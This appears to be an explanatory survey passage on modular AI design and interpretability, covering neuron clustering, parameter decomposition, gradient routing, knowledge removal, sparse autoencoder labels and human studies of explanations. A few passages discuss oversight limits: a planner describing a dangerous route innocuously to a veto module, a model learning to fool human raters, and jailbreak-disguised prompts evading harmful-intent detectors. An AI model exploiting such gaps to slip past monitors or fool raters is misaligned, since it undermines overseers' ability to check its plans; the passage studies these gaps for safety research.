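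A group of agents can also behave badly when each agent behaves well on its own. Agents that are capable enough to model one another can foresee how their actions will affect the group and act accordingly, but agents that understand only their own task can't. Suppose two delivery robots meet on a narrow pavement and each waits for the other to pass. They will stand there until somebody moves them, even though both have accurate perception, sensible rewards and competent planners. Since neither robot has a faulty part to replace, the designers have to change the rule for meetings, perhaps by letting the robot with the lower serial number go first.

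Defenders of building AI systems from parts accept that interpretable parts don't guarantee an interpretable system, but argue that people can design systems that are interpretable, as engineers often do. Someone who understands transistors can treat a group of them as a memory cell, and a group of memory cells as a memory, ignoring the details of the level below each time. On this view, a trained network is opaque because nobody designed such levels for it, not because combining parts always makes a system opaque.

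This is a good answer to the claim that interpretable systems are impossible, but it doesn't show that people would understand such systems well enough to make them safe. People roughly understand large computer systems and institutions, yet are still surprised by them. That level of understanding may be enough to run a payroll, but not to guarantee that a powerful agent will never do serious harm.

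The two sides also disagree about interfaces. A few parts with simple exchanges leave less room for surprises than thousands of parts with complicated ones. People who hope to oversee a large network of assistants generally have to assume that language is a good enough interface between the assistants. Wentworth considers it leaky, pointing out that clients often fail to explain what they want to a seller even when both understand all the words. If an instruction to an agent's planner leaves out something important, an inspector can understand the message and still not notice the omission.

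Another reply is to look for safety in how the parts are arranged. Safety engineers do this with a method called STPA. They draw the system as controllers, the processes these control, and the feedback from those processes, then work out how each controller could make the whole system unsafe. An engineer who drew the two robots this way would see that each was waiting for a signal that the other would never send.

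Designers might also try to add a safety module that vetoes dangerous plans. Recognising a bad route is often easier than finding a good one, so a module that could recognise every dangerous plan might still be unable to produce good ones. The common objection that such a module should be put in charge and the rest of the AI discarded therefore goes too far. But the module can check only the plans it receives, as the planner describes them. If the planner describes a route across a playground as a short cut, the module needs its own map to detect the danger.

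### The price of keeping parts separate

An agent made of readable parts might work but still lose out to a cheaper one. Carlsmith expects open agency to become significantly more expensive than the alternatives, particularly if much of the important thinking has to go through exchanges that people can read. Developers who drop this requirement can let the parts share an opaque memory and train the whole agent together.

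Training a robot's perception and planning parts together can improve its driving but make the parts harder to replace. A perception part that passes on only distances discards other useful information, such as whether a pedestrian is looking at a phone. If engineers train the two parts together, the perception part may learn to report shorter distances for people who aren't paying attention. The planner will then give those people more room, and the robot will drive better. But the reading is no longer a distance, and although the robot's diagram still shows two separate parts, a mechanic who replaces the perception part with an accurate one will lose the improvement.

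Carlsmith thinks open agency may sometimes be worth the extra cost. Customers may want agents they can understand and steer even if they are not worried about catastrophe, so commercial incentives could favour open agency to some extent. An agent too expensive for everyday work could also be useful for occasional tasks where trust matters most, such as research on making other AI systems safe.

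## Modules inside neural networks, found after training or built in

A mechanic can replace the delivery robot's perception part because its designers made it a separate part. In a large trained network, nobody has decided which weights should do which job. If ordinary training produces modules anyway, engineers could find and repair them one at a time. Otherwise, developers would have to change the training to produce them.

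### Clusters of neurons

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for groups of neurons that connect strongly with one another and weakly with the rest of the network. They measured each connection by the size of its weight, ignoring the sign, and used an algorithm to divide the neurons into groups, usually twelve. They scored each division by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

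n-cut = Σ (connection weight leaving group i) / (all connection weight attached to group i)

Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leads outside it. A network with no connections between its groups scores 0.

If a few weights are much larger than the others, a network will look somewhat clustered by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer many times and checked whether the trained network was more clusterable than its shuffled versions.

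Trained networks were often more clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves. In one test, researchers trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, using dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, and pruning, which in this case deleted 90% of the weights. When they divided the neurons into ten groups, every network was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffled versions. On average, about 67% of a group's connection weight led outside it, compared with 74% after shuffling. So the groups are real, but they are far from Simon's weakly connected parts, because about twice as much connection weight leaves a typical group as stays inside it. When the researchers divided such networks into only two groups, none was significantly clusterable.

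The results also depended on the network and the task. Six published networks trained on ImageNet were all more clusterable than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled versions. A mid-sized network trained on a smaller set of photographs usually wasn't, unless its training included both dropout and pruning. In another experiment, networks saw two digits side by side. Some had to add the digits and give the last digit of the sum, while others saw the same digit twice and only had to name it. The networks that added were more clusterable compared with their shuffled versions, perhaps because they could process the two halves of the picture separately.

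Filan and colleagues also tried to make networks more clusterable. One method penalises a network during training for being hard to divide into groups. In small pruned networks, it reduced the share of connection weight leading outside a group from 59% to 46%, but accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Another method, which needs less computation, assigns the neurons to random groups before training, then strengthens the connections within each group and weakens those between groups. This did not reduce accuracy, and it made simple fully connected networks more clusterable, but it had much less effect on convolutional networks, which are widely used for images.

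### Weights that do one job

The n-cut shows how neurons are connected but not what any group of them does. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) chose a task and searched for the weights that perform it. They froze a trained network's weights and gave each one an on/off switch, then trained the switches to keep the network accurate on the task while turning off as many weights as possible. The weights left on are the module for that task. Reversing all the switches turns the module off and shows what the network can do without it.

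In the clearest experiment, a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. An efficient network would learn addition once and use the same weights for both sums. The researchers tried a feedforward network, which passes its input through the layers once, and a recurrent network, which works in several steps. They gave the feedforward network one pair at a time so that it could share weights between the sums.

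| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| Recurrent | Those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| Recurrent | Those for c + d | 99% | 2% |

Both networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights. An engineer could therefore remove one adder and leave the other almost untouched, but to correct a mistake in how the network adds, she would have to find and fix both. A large network might contain many more copies of a skill, and she would have no list of them.

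When the network had to add or multiply the same pair of numbers, it used partly separate weights for the two operations and shared more weights in the first and last layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are similar. They suggest that networks have difficulty sending data from different places to one shared module because the weights that route the data also change it.

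The same problem appeared in a language task, translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. The researchers trained a network on all kinds of commands, then trained the switches on commands that covered every rule but left out some combinations. The remaining weights did much worse on the missing combinations. The network evidently had extra weights for particular combinations, even though the same rules applied to all of them.

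Csordás and colleagues studied networks that sorted photographs into ten classes, and removed the weights that only one class needed. Accuracy on that class dropped sharply, while the other classes lost little. Without its aeroplane weights, a network tended to mistake aeroplanes for birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background.

### Splitting the weights into components

A division into clusters puts each neuron in one group, although many neurons do several jobs. Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead. The weights between two layers form a table of numbers, the matrix W, which one can write as a sum of simple components:

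W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

A component measures how strongly the activations x point along its reading direction v, then adds that much of its writing direction u to the result, so its contribution is (v · x)u. A layer may have more components than neurons, which allows for superposition.

Countless sets of components add up to the same W. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, look for a set in which each input needs as few components as possible. A small additional network estimates how important each component is for the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1. The procedure multiplies each component by a random number m between g and 1, and trains the components so that the network still gives the same output:

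W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The procedure must keep a component if g is 1, but may keep, weaken or remove it if g is 0. A penalty on large values of g prevents the additional network from assigning them to every component.

Testing many combinations of components helps rule out decompositions that merely memorise answers. Such a decomposition could have one component for each training input that produces exactly the right output, with all the other components treated as irrelevant to that input. This would reveal nothing about how the network works, but the test would catch it because the components would interfere with one another whenever several were left in. Testing combinations also exposes parts that cancel out, such as the inaccurate dog finder and the counter that makes up for it. Removing both leaves the answer unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the procedure has to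 treat both as important.

The 2025 method recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter version, which also tests combinations of removals that an adversary chooses to disrupt the output, to a language model with 67 million parameters. The paper reports about 10,000 components in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. Many of the components had a recognisable job. Designers divide attention layers, which move information between tokens, into units called attention heads. The components in these layers often spread over several heads, so the parts a network learns need not match the divisions its designers built in.

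One group of components predicts closing brackets. After an opening angle bracket, a letter, a comma and another letter, the model gave a closing angle bracket a 55% probability. Removing one of two components lowered this to 16%, removing the other lowered it to 24%, and removing both lowered it to 5%. The model then favoured other closing marks, such as a round bracket, which suggests that the two components help it choose the right closing mark.

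The decomposition is still approximate. When the researchers ran the model with only the components rated as important to some degree, it predicted text about as well as the original model had after 12% of its training. An adversary that searched for long enough could also change the model's predictions drastically by removing only supposedly unimportant components, so an engineer can't assume that all of these are safe to delete. The model is also tiny. Gemma, the model Goodfire trained to hallucinate less, has about 180 times as many parameters. Goodfire's researchers also led the decomposition work.

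### Finding a fact and changing it

Even a perfect map of a network might not show where to repair it. Researchers often use causal tracing to find where a language model stores a fact. For example, they distort the words "Eiffel Tower" in the input until the model no longer names Paris, then restore the original activations in one place at a time. If restoring a layer brings "Paris" back, they conclude that the layer helps store or retrieve the fact.

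*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layer identified by tracing wasn't the best one to edit. The tracing results gave no insight into which layer to change when replacing an old fact with a new one. The paper also tested other kinds of edit, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. For one kind, the tracing results were related to how well the edit worked, but the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

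If the delivery robot's distance readings are all half a metre too short, an engineer can correct the perception part or have the planner add half a metre to every reading. The second repair works even though the fault is in the perception part. So a successful edit is poor evidence that the engineer has found the fault, and knowing where the fault is doesn't tell her where an edit will be easiest.

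She may still have a reason to repair the fault at its source. If the robot also has an emergency brake that uses the distance reading, correcting only the planner leaves the brake with the wrong distance. A fair test of whether locating a fault helps would therefore measure how an edit affects the rest of the system, as well as whether it fixes the original problem.

Bushnaq and colleagues made such measurements in a small experiment. They wanted their language model to complete every text emoticon as a surprised face, which ends in the letter "o", without changing how it used colons and semicolons elsewhere. They found six components in one layer that responded specifically to the first characters of emoticons. They picked one, kept its reading direction and replaced its writing direction with one that made "o" more likely. The edit worked, but it had some side effects.

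They compared the edit with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects on nearby text than the edit did, but more across the whole dataset. With 947 examples, it did better than the edit on both measures. The researchers had also chosen a case that favoured the edit, since the model seemed to have a few components devoted to emoticons. They consider the method promising mainly where correctly labelled examples are hard to get or where people need to understand the edit.

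The comparison slightly understates the value of finding the component, because the component also helped the researchers choose LoRA's training examples, which were passages where it mattered. In practice, an engineer might use a component to find examples of a fault and then fix the fault by fine-tuning. SHIFT, which removed gender-related features from a profession classifier, is better evidence that finding the right parts can lead directly to a repair. But SHIFT only had to remove information, and correcting a fact also requires adding new information.

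### Locate, intervene, certify

One proposal would make debugging the main aim of interpretability. Engineers would locate the mechanism responsible for a fault, change it predictably and without damaging anything else, and then certify that the fault is gone and that everything else they care about is unchanged.

Each step requires more than researchers usually attempt. To locate a mechanism, engineers have to find a part that is active when the fault occurs, and also search for cases where the fault occurs without the mechanism or the mechanism is active without causing the fault. For the emoticon edit, they would look for emoticons that the chosen component misses. There are probably some, since five other components do similar work.

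Certification has to cover every input in a clearly limited domain, not just a sample. Software engineers can prove that a particular routine never reads memory it shouldn't, even though they can't prove that a web browser will never crash. Similarly, engineers might prove that one part of a language model can't activate a forbidden feature on a certain set of inputs, even though nobody could prove that the model will never produce anything harmful.

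A narrow interface makes this much easier. If the planner receives only the distance to the nearest pedestrian, from 0 to 50 metres in steps of a centimetre, and the robot's speed, from 0 to 2 metres per second in steps of a centimetre per second, it has 5,001 × 201 possible inputs, or roughly one million. A computer could try all of them after each repair, but it could never try every possible camera image. The certificate would cover only the planner, so the robot could still hit someone if its perception part gave the wrong distance.

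Language models rarely have such small domains. Engineers would need software that can prove claims about whole ranges of inputs at once, and attention makes such proofs difficult. Supporters of the proposal therefore want developers to redesign parts of these models so the software can handle them. Bushnaq and colleagues took the first two steps on a small scale, but they measured side effects as averages over samples of text. This evidence is much weaker than certification because an average can be low even when there are rare failures.

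### Sending lessons to chosen weights

If finding modules after training is so difficult, developers can try to decide beforehand where the network learns each thing. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this with a mask that determines which weights may learn from which examples. In its simplest form, the change to weight i after example x is

Δwᵢ = −η × mᵢ(x) × gᵢ(x)

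where η sets the size of the step, g is the gradient of the error with respect to that weight, and m is 1 if the weight may learn from the example and 0 if not. In ordinary training, every m is 1.

Gradient routing lets trainers reserve a block of a model's weights for one subject, such as dangerous biology. When a text covers that subject, only the reserved block learns from it. After training, they delete the block, hoping to remove most of what the model learned from those texts. In 2025, Shilov and colleagues developed a successor to gradient routing for removing knowledge from language models.

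The approach might also help when human feedback is imperfect. If people rate a model's work on mathematics, trainers could use the ratings to update only the weights for mathematics. The model should then have less opportunity to learn how to fool the raters. This has not been demonstrated, and it requires the model's knowledge of mathematics to be separate from its knowledge of people.

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, note that gradient routing requires people to specify both the weights and the data. If the filter used to sort the data catches 95% of a million texts on dangerous biology, the other 50,000 train the rest of the network as usual. The reserved block may still take up some of what the network learns from them, because it already helps to predict such texts and so leaves less error for the other weights to correct.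 Experiments are needed to test whether it takes up enough.

The modules in FlexOlmo, a language model from 2025, are entire sub-networks called experts. Its developers combined experts that had been trained separately on different collections of data, and its users can leave an expert out. For instance, if a publisher withdraws permission to use its articles, the operators can remove the expert trained on them and keep the others.

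Such an expert is clearly labeled, but by its source of data rather than by a concept. A newspaper's expert might contain knowledge of elections, recipes and football, so an engineer who wants to correct a mistake about elections still has to search inside it. Removing the expert doesn't guarantee that the model loses the facts in an article, because other experts may have learned them from other sources.

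### Modules that form by themselves

Soligo and colleagues took an approach that doesn't require anyone to choose the modules. They gave every neuron a position on a plane and penalised connections according to their length as well as their strength. For a connection of weight w and adjusted length d, the penalty is proportional to

log(d|w| + 1)

The logarithm makes the penalty smaller for a few strong connections than for many weak ones. If d is 1, two connections of weight 1 add about 1.39 to the penalty, and a single connection of weight 2 adds about 1.10. During training, the procedure also swaps neurons' positions whenever this lowers the total penalty, so neurons that work together end up side by side.

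The researchers trained small policies, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, to play simple games on a grid. In one game, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles. Another was a three-dimensional version of the first, and in a third the agent had to go to the correct one of two keys. As the penalty increased, the networks separated into modules for different directions of movement, such as one for left and right and another for up and down. An algorithm could find these modules by combining information about the connections between neurons and about which neurons were active together.

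The researchers checked the labels by disabling one module at a time, and found that the labels described some modules better than others. In a network trained to find keys, disabling the up-and-down module reduced up-and-down movements by 95%. In a network trained with a weaker penalty, disabling one module reduced up-and-down movements by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left-and-right movements by only 42%.

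The modules reduced performance more in some games than in others. At the point where they appeared, the agents succeeded about 11% less often with obstacles in two dimensions and 12.5% less often in three, but only 0.8% less often in the game with keys. Training took 17% longer, but the finished networks had about 90% to 97% fewer parameters, so they also need less computation to run.

The same penalty helped the researchers find a flaw in a policy for the video game Pong. The sparse network still relied heavily on the opponent's position, because the opponent always followed the ball. The policy would fail against an opponent that moved differently. The researchers trained new policies without that input, and these played only slightly worse. This is a good example of interpretability leading to a repair, though the repair came from changing the inputs and retraining rather than from replacing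 a module.

### Blurred boundaries

Nothing in training preserves a boundary between modules if crossing it reduces the error. So the robot's distance reading can stop representing distance, and inside a single network there may be no value with an agreed meaning to begin with.

Human programmers also blur the boundaries between modules. MySQL, a widely used database program, contains a function of more than 1,500 lines that refers to hundreds of variables. It runs in the inner loop of almost every search for data, and programmers have been optimising it for about 20 years. Each improvement could use any variable that was already available. If people who value readable code can produce such a function, a training procedure that scores only the output is likely to blur the boundaries even more.

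A more hopeful argument is based on modules' need to communicate. If two parts of a network work together, the receiving part has to interpret messages consistently. If a third part also needs to send something to that receiver, reusing the existing format may be easier than establishing another. Researchers who worked out the format could then read every message that uses it, and editing those messages should have relatively few side effects because the channel carrying them exists for communication.

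The experiment with two sums counts against this argument. The network could have converted both pairs of numbers to a common format and used one adder, but learning addition twice was easier. Those networks were small and had no built-in mechanism for routing data. Larger models with attention can copy information more easily, so they may reuse modules more. But Csordás and colleagues also tested a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on translating commands, and it too relied on weights that only certain combinations needed.

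### Modules that people can't name

A network's n-cut is easy to calculate, and training can lower it, but people may still not understand the resulting groups, even if the boundaries between them are sharp. Critics of research on clusterability say that a mathematically convenient property has no special connection to human concepts. Filan and colleagues claim only that dividing a network into meaningful clusters should help engineers interpret it.

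The critics also worry about cost. On one rough estimate, researchers had spent about ten person-years, worth $2.5 million, understanding one image classifier that cost about $50 to train. Understanding it thus cost about 50,000 times as much as training it. Even if modularity reduced that ratio to 100, developers might refuse to pay.

Defenders reply that the first attempt is unusually expensive because researchers are still learning what to look for. Training costs may also grow faster than the cost of understanding. An early study of language models suggested that training costs grow with the number of parameters to the power of 1.6. If so, and if the cost of understanding grows in direct proportion to the number of parameters, the ratio of understanding costs to training costs would be about 63 times smaller for a model 1,000 times larger. Understanding that model would still cost about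 800 times as much as training it. But the estimate counts only human labour, and computers can now do some of the work. Bushnaq and colleagues, for instance, labelled their components automatically.

Larger models may also be harder to understand because people lack intuition for some of their inputs. People can recognise a detector for floppy ears because they know what dogs look like, but they have no similar intuition for DNA or the structure of drugs. Defenders expect specialists who understand such inputs to work through the network one module at a time, using each module's outputs to interpret the next. But this requires a good description at every step, and a mistake in interpreting an early module would affect the interpretation of all the later ones.

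Developers could avoid some of these problems by building a system from small modules and understanding each one before adding the next. They would give up the advantages of training everything together, so the system might not compete with an ordinary one. As a compromise, they could train a moderately capable network in the usual way, study its modules and reuse the ones they understand in a more capable system.

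### Removing a part and replacing it

The robot's mechanic wants to install a better part, which is harder than removing one because the rest of the network has to use the new part's output correctly, rather than just work without the old part. Most of the experiments demonstrate only removal.

| Work | What happened to the part | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | The researchers deleted the weights for one sum or one class of photograph | Removal |
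| Soligo and colleagues | They disabled a module or reversed the sign of its weights | Removal or deliberate damage |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | They deleted two components that help to close brackets | Removal |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | They gave an emoticon component a new writing direction | Replacement of one part's output |
| *Does Localization Inform Editing?* | The researchers overwrote a stored fact | Replacement of a fact, not a module |

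Gradient routing for dangerous knowledge is also a case of removal. FlexOlmo comes closer to having replaceable parts, because its developers planned from the start for separately trained experts to work together. The emoticon edit was a true replacement, though a very small one, because the researchers chose the new behaviour and wrote it into a single component.

Removing a module often leaves some of the skill behind. After Csordás and colleagues deleted the weights for one sum, the feedforward network still got 20% of those sums right, compared with about 1% for random guessing. Keeping a fifth of the original ability hardly matters for a skill such as addition, but it could be far too much for designing a pathogen. A model might also infer a deleted fact from others it still has.

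Further training may undo a removal. Developers can check for this by fine-tuning the model, and another that never saw the deleted material, on a small amount of that material. If the first model regains the skill much faster than the second learns it, some of the knowledge was probably still there, even if the first model had failed every test before the fine-tuning. Developers who publish a model's weights need this test most, because anyone can then fine-tune the model.

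Replacing a module badly can do more harm than removing it. In their three-dimensional game, Soligo and colleagues found that disabling a module reduced the agent's success by 36% on average, while reversing its weights reduced it by 73%. In the game with keys, up-and-down moves normally led to success 37 times for each failure. Disabling the module for those moves lowered the ratio to 9 to 1, and reversing its weights led to 103 failures for every success. The agent mostly stopped moving in a module's direction when that module was disabled, but went the wrong way when its weights were reversed.

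Engineers could test replacement by training two networks on the same task and swapping a module between them. In ordinary networks this would probably fail, even if both modules did the same job equally well, because each network would have learned its own format for passing on the results. Engineers could instead set the format before training, as with the robot's 512 unlabelled numbers, then measure how much this reduces accuracy and test whether the swapped module works.

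## Whether people read components correctly

A label like "distance to pedestrians" on the delivery robot's diagram helps a mechanic only if the label is faithful and she draws the right conclusion from it. Concept leakage and misnamed modules make a label unfaithful. But people can also misunderstand a faithful label, or overlook it among a hundred others.

### Scoring a label

A label predicts which text will activate a feature, so researchers can test it on text that its writer didn't see. Suppose a feature in a language model is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", and someone labels it "typing errors". A scorer, usually another language model, is given the label and a mixture of excerpts, and picks out the ones it expects to activate the feature. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this detection score and two others. For the fuzz score, the scorer is given excerpts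 with some words marked, and judges whether the marked words activated the feature or were chosen at random. The embedding score doesn't use a scorer. It converts the label and the excerpts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures whether the label is closer to the excerpts that activate the feature than to the others. All three scores run from 0 to 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A label with a high detection score and a low fuzz score probably describes the right topic but not the exact words that activate the feature.

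A score also depends on which other excerpts are in the mixture. Kim and colleagues show two features in Gemma-2-9b that both respond to tokens starting with "sta". The label "tokens starting with 'sta'" should score well for either feature if the other excerpts are random text. But if those excerpts all activate the other feature, the scorer will mark every excerpt as a match and get half of them wrong. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a harder test of this kind, with up to 50 excerpts in which the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. It also uses two language models to score each other's labels, so that neither scores its own.

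The other test of a label is to alter the feature and see whether the output changes as predicted, which works only if the engineer changes nothing else. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly, so if she puts the rebuilt version into the model, she also removes whatever the reconstruction missed, and that loss may change the output by itself. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe an edit that avoids this by keeping the original activations x and adding only the difference:

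x′ = x + D(f′ − f)

Here f and f′ are the feature strengths before and after the edit, and D is the decoder.

Even a clean edit can have the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, which we can illustrate with two numbers inside the robot. The number a is 1 when a pedestrian is near and 0 otherwise, but no other part reads it. The number b would apply the brakes, but it is 0 in every real scene. An engineer suspects that the direction d = (1, 1)/√2 represents pedestrians. She takes the activations from a scene with a pedestrian, (1, 0), and copies what lies along d into an empty scene, (0, 0). This gives

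((1, 0) · d)d = (0.5, 0.5)

so b rises to 0.5 and the robot brakes. She concludes that it uses d to brake for pedestrians, although b has never braked for anyone. The opposite mistake is possible too. If she removes a feature that the robot does use, a second part that tracks the same thing may take over, and she'll conclude that the feature was irrelevant.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask that an explanation match the model's own steps layer by layer, as well as its outputs. They point out that mechanistic interpretability depends on the conjecture that people can understand the methods by which networks generalise. If the conjecture is false for some network, better tests will show which labels for its components are wrong but won't supply correct ones.

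### How often labels fail

An overall failure rate is hard to give because real features have no correct labels to compare against, and people can't check them all. According to Kim and colleagues, studies typically inspect around a hundred features by hand, out of at least 16,384 in a sparse autoencoder, or about 0.6% at most.

Researchers can measure exactly how many features a sparse autoencoder misses if they make the data themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from known features, then trained four leading sparse autoencoder designs on them. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. A reconstruction can come close to the right total with the wrong parts, just as 12 can be 5 + 7 or 4 + 8.

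These figures are not estimates for real language models, whose activations may be easier or harder to take apart. Results on artificial data also vary greatly with the settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues report another experiment in which one design recovered 98.4% of the features when it could use 20 at a time but 23.4% when it could use 50.

Heap and colleagues compared trained language models with models whose weights they had randomised, and in several settings the features got similar average label scores. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so a good score doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. Perhaps many of the labels describe patterns in the text, such as a particular word, that survive even in a random network. An inspector may learn nothing about the model's training from such a label, even if the label is accurate.

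Kim and colleagues separate failures by their source, which helps researchers choose a fix. Sometimes the feature is sound, but the model that wrote the label missed a spelling pattern or a shared topic, and a better prompt may produce a better label. In other cases, the feature responds to unrelated things, or two features split one concept arbitrarily. No short label will then be accurate, so researchers have to retrain the sparse autoencoder or discard the feature.

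Checking a model is especially difficult when a concept is split across several features. A feature that seems to represent mathematics may not activate on the word "algebra" because another feature does instead. Similarly, an inspector who sees no activation in a feature labelled "deception" could wrongly conclude that the model is being honest.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

Imperfect labels might still be good enough for practical work. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect when users of a chat model wanted help with something harmful. They trained their detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful test prompts were disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as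 requests for synonyms of the words in a dangerous request.

A detector built from a few meaningful sparse autoencoder features did worse on new data than an ordinary linear probe trained directly on the activations. The researchers had expected it to do better because it would have less room to pick up accidental cues. The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new prompts. A detector with a single feature couldn't fit even the training data, and one with about 20 features did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on the new ones. Further training of the sparse autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the reconstructed activations, which suggests that the sparse autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent.

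The features helped in one way, by quickly showing the researchers that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited too. They think they could have found the problem without the features, given more time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods did about as well at finding accidental cues and poor data, and that adding sparse autoencoders to a set of other probes did not consistently improve results. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, by the same team, says that promising results repeatedly misled them at first, and that the improvements disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong rival method.

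Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly at changing what models do. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test that tried to make a Llama model answer in a chosen language. Adding a direction computed from average activations scored 84.5, while the same method applied to sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two versions edited different layers, so the features may not account for the whole difference.

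Smith and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual way of averaging label scores, which counts every feature equally. Suppose 99 features have excellent labels and are each active on one token in a thousand, while one feature has a useless label and is active on every second token. The badly labelled feature accounts for about 83% of the activity, so an inspector reading an ordinary sentence would mostly see that feature. Smith and colleagues therefore explored weighting each score by how often the feature is active.

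After these and other disappointing results, the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. The experiments are evidence against this one tool more than against looking inside models, since the probe that outperformed it also used activations. Sparse autoencoders may still be worth using where people don't know what to train a probe for, as with gender in SHIFT.

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

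The labels in a simple formula are not in doubt, so researchers can use one to study only how people read them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Some also saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while for others the formula was hidden. The model used either those two features or eight.

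The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom had no model. Those with one guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the formula with two features were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so in that sense they understood it, but they didn't follow it any more closely than people who saw the black box with eight features. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better on average by copying the model.

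The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made the prediction far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this prediction than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in the second experiment, where 750 people saw prices scaled down to typical American levels.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing its formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd apartment. They tested this with 800 more people, half of whom saw a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the mistake if they didn't get the message, but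 made no significant difference if they did.

So the problem was partly how and when people saw the formula, which designers can change. They could warn users about unusual cases, ask for an estimate first, or hide the details until someone requests them. The participants were also members of the public working with one simple model, and engineers or doctors might do better. The formula didn't help participants who were busy estimating a price, but it did help the researchers, who were looking for a fault. They could tell from the weight on bathrooms where the model would go wrong, and they used this to design the trap.

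### Faults that nobody mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked people to judge whether a model was sound. They made some image classifiers faulty by altering the training pictures. For one classifier, they put a hospital's tag on every hand x-ray from children before puberty, so it learned to rely on the tag instead of the bones. Other classifiers learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the cue to other pictures switched its answer to the class paired with that cue more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

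In the human study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated classifiers of dog breeds. A rating of 1 meant they would definitely not recommend the classifier for use, and 5 meant they definitely would. The researchers told some of them that the classifier might rely on a false cue. Most people also saw one of three kinds of explanation, while a control group saw only the predictions. The median ratings were:

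| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map of important pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among people who weren't warned, those who saw an explanation rated the faulty classifier a point lower than those who saw only predictions, which suggests they hesitated but didn't reject it. Those who saw training pictures gave the sound classifier the same middling rating, so the pictures didn't help them tell the two apart. Only people who were warned and saw concept scores rejected the faulty classifier.

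The concept scores worked because someone had already put the false cue on the list of concepts. A person who suspects the hospital tag can also paste it onto a few x-rays and see whether the classifier's answers change, which is how Adebayo and colleagues established that their classifiers were faulty. Heat maps also tended to highlight the tag even in sound classifiers that ignored it, so an engineer who trusted them would sometimes try to fix a model that wasn't broken.

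*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown cues, and argues that some may be effective. But even if faulty and sound models produce measurably different explanations, a person who sees only one model still has to recognise that something is wrong. The labelled features in SHIFT may make this easier than a heat map, because the person can read the problem in a label such as "female-associated language". To find out, researchers would have to repeat the SHIFT experiment with outside judges.

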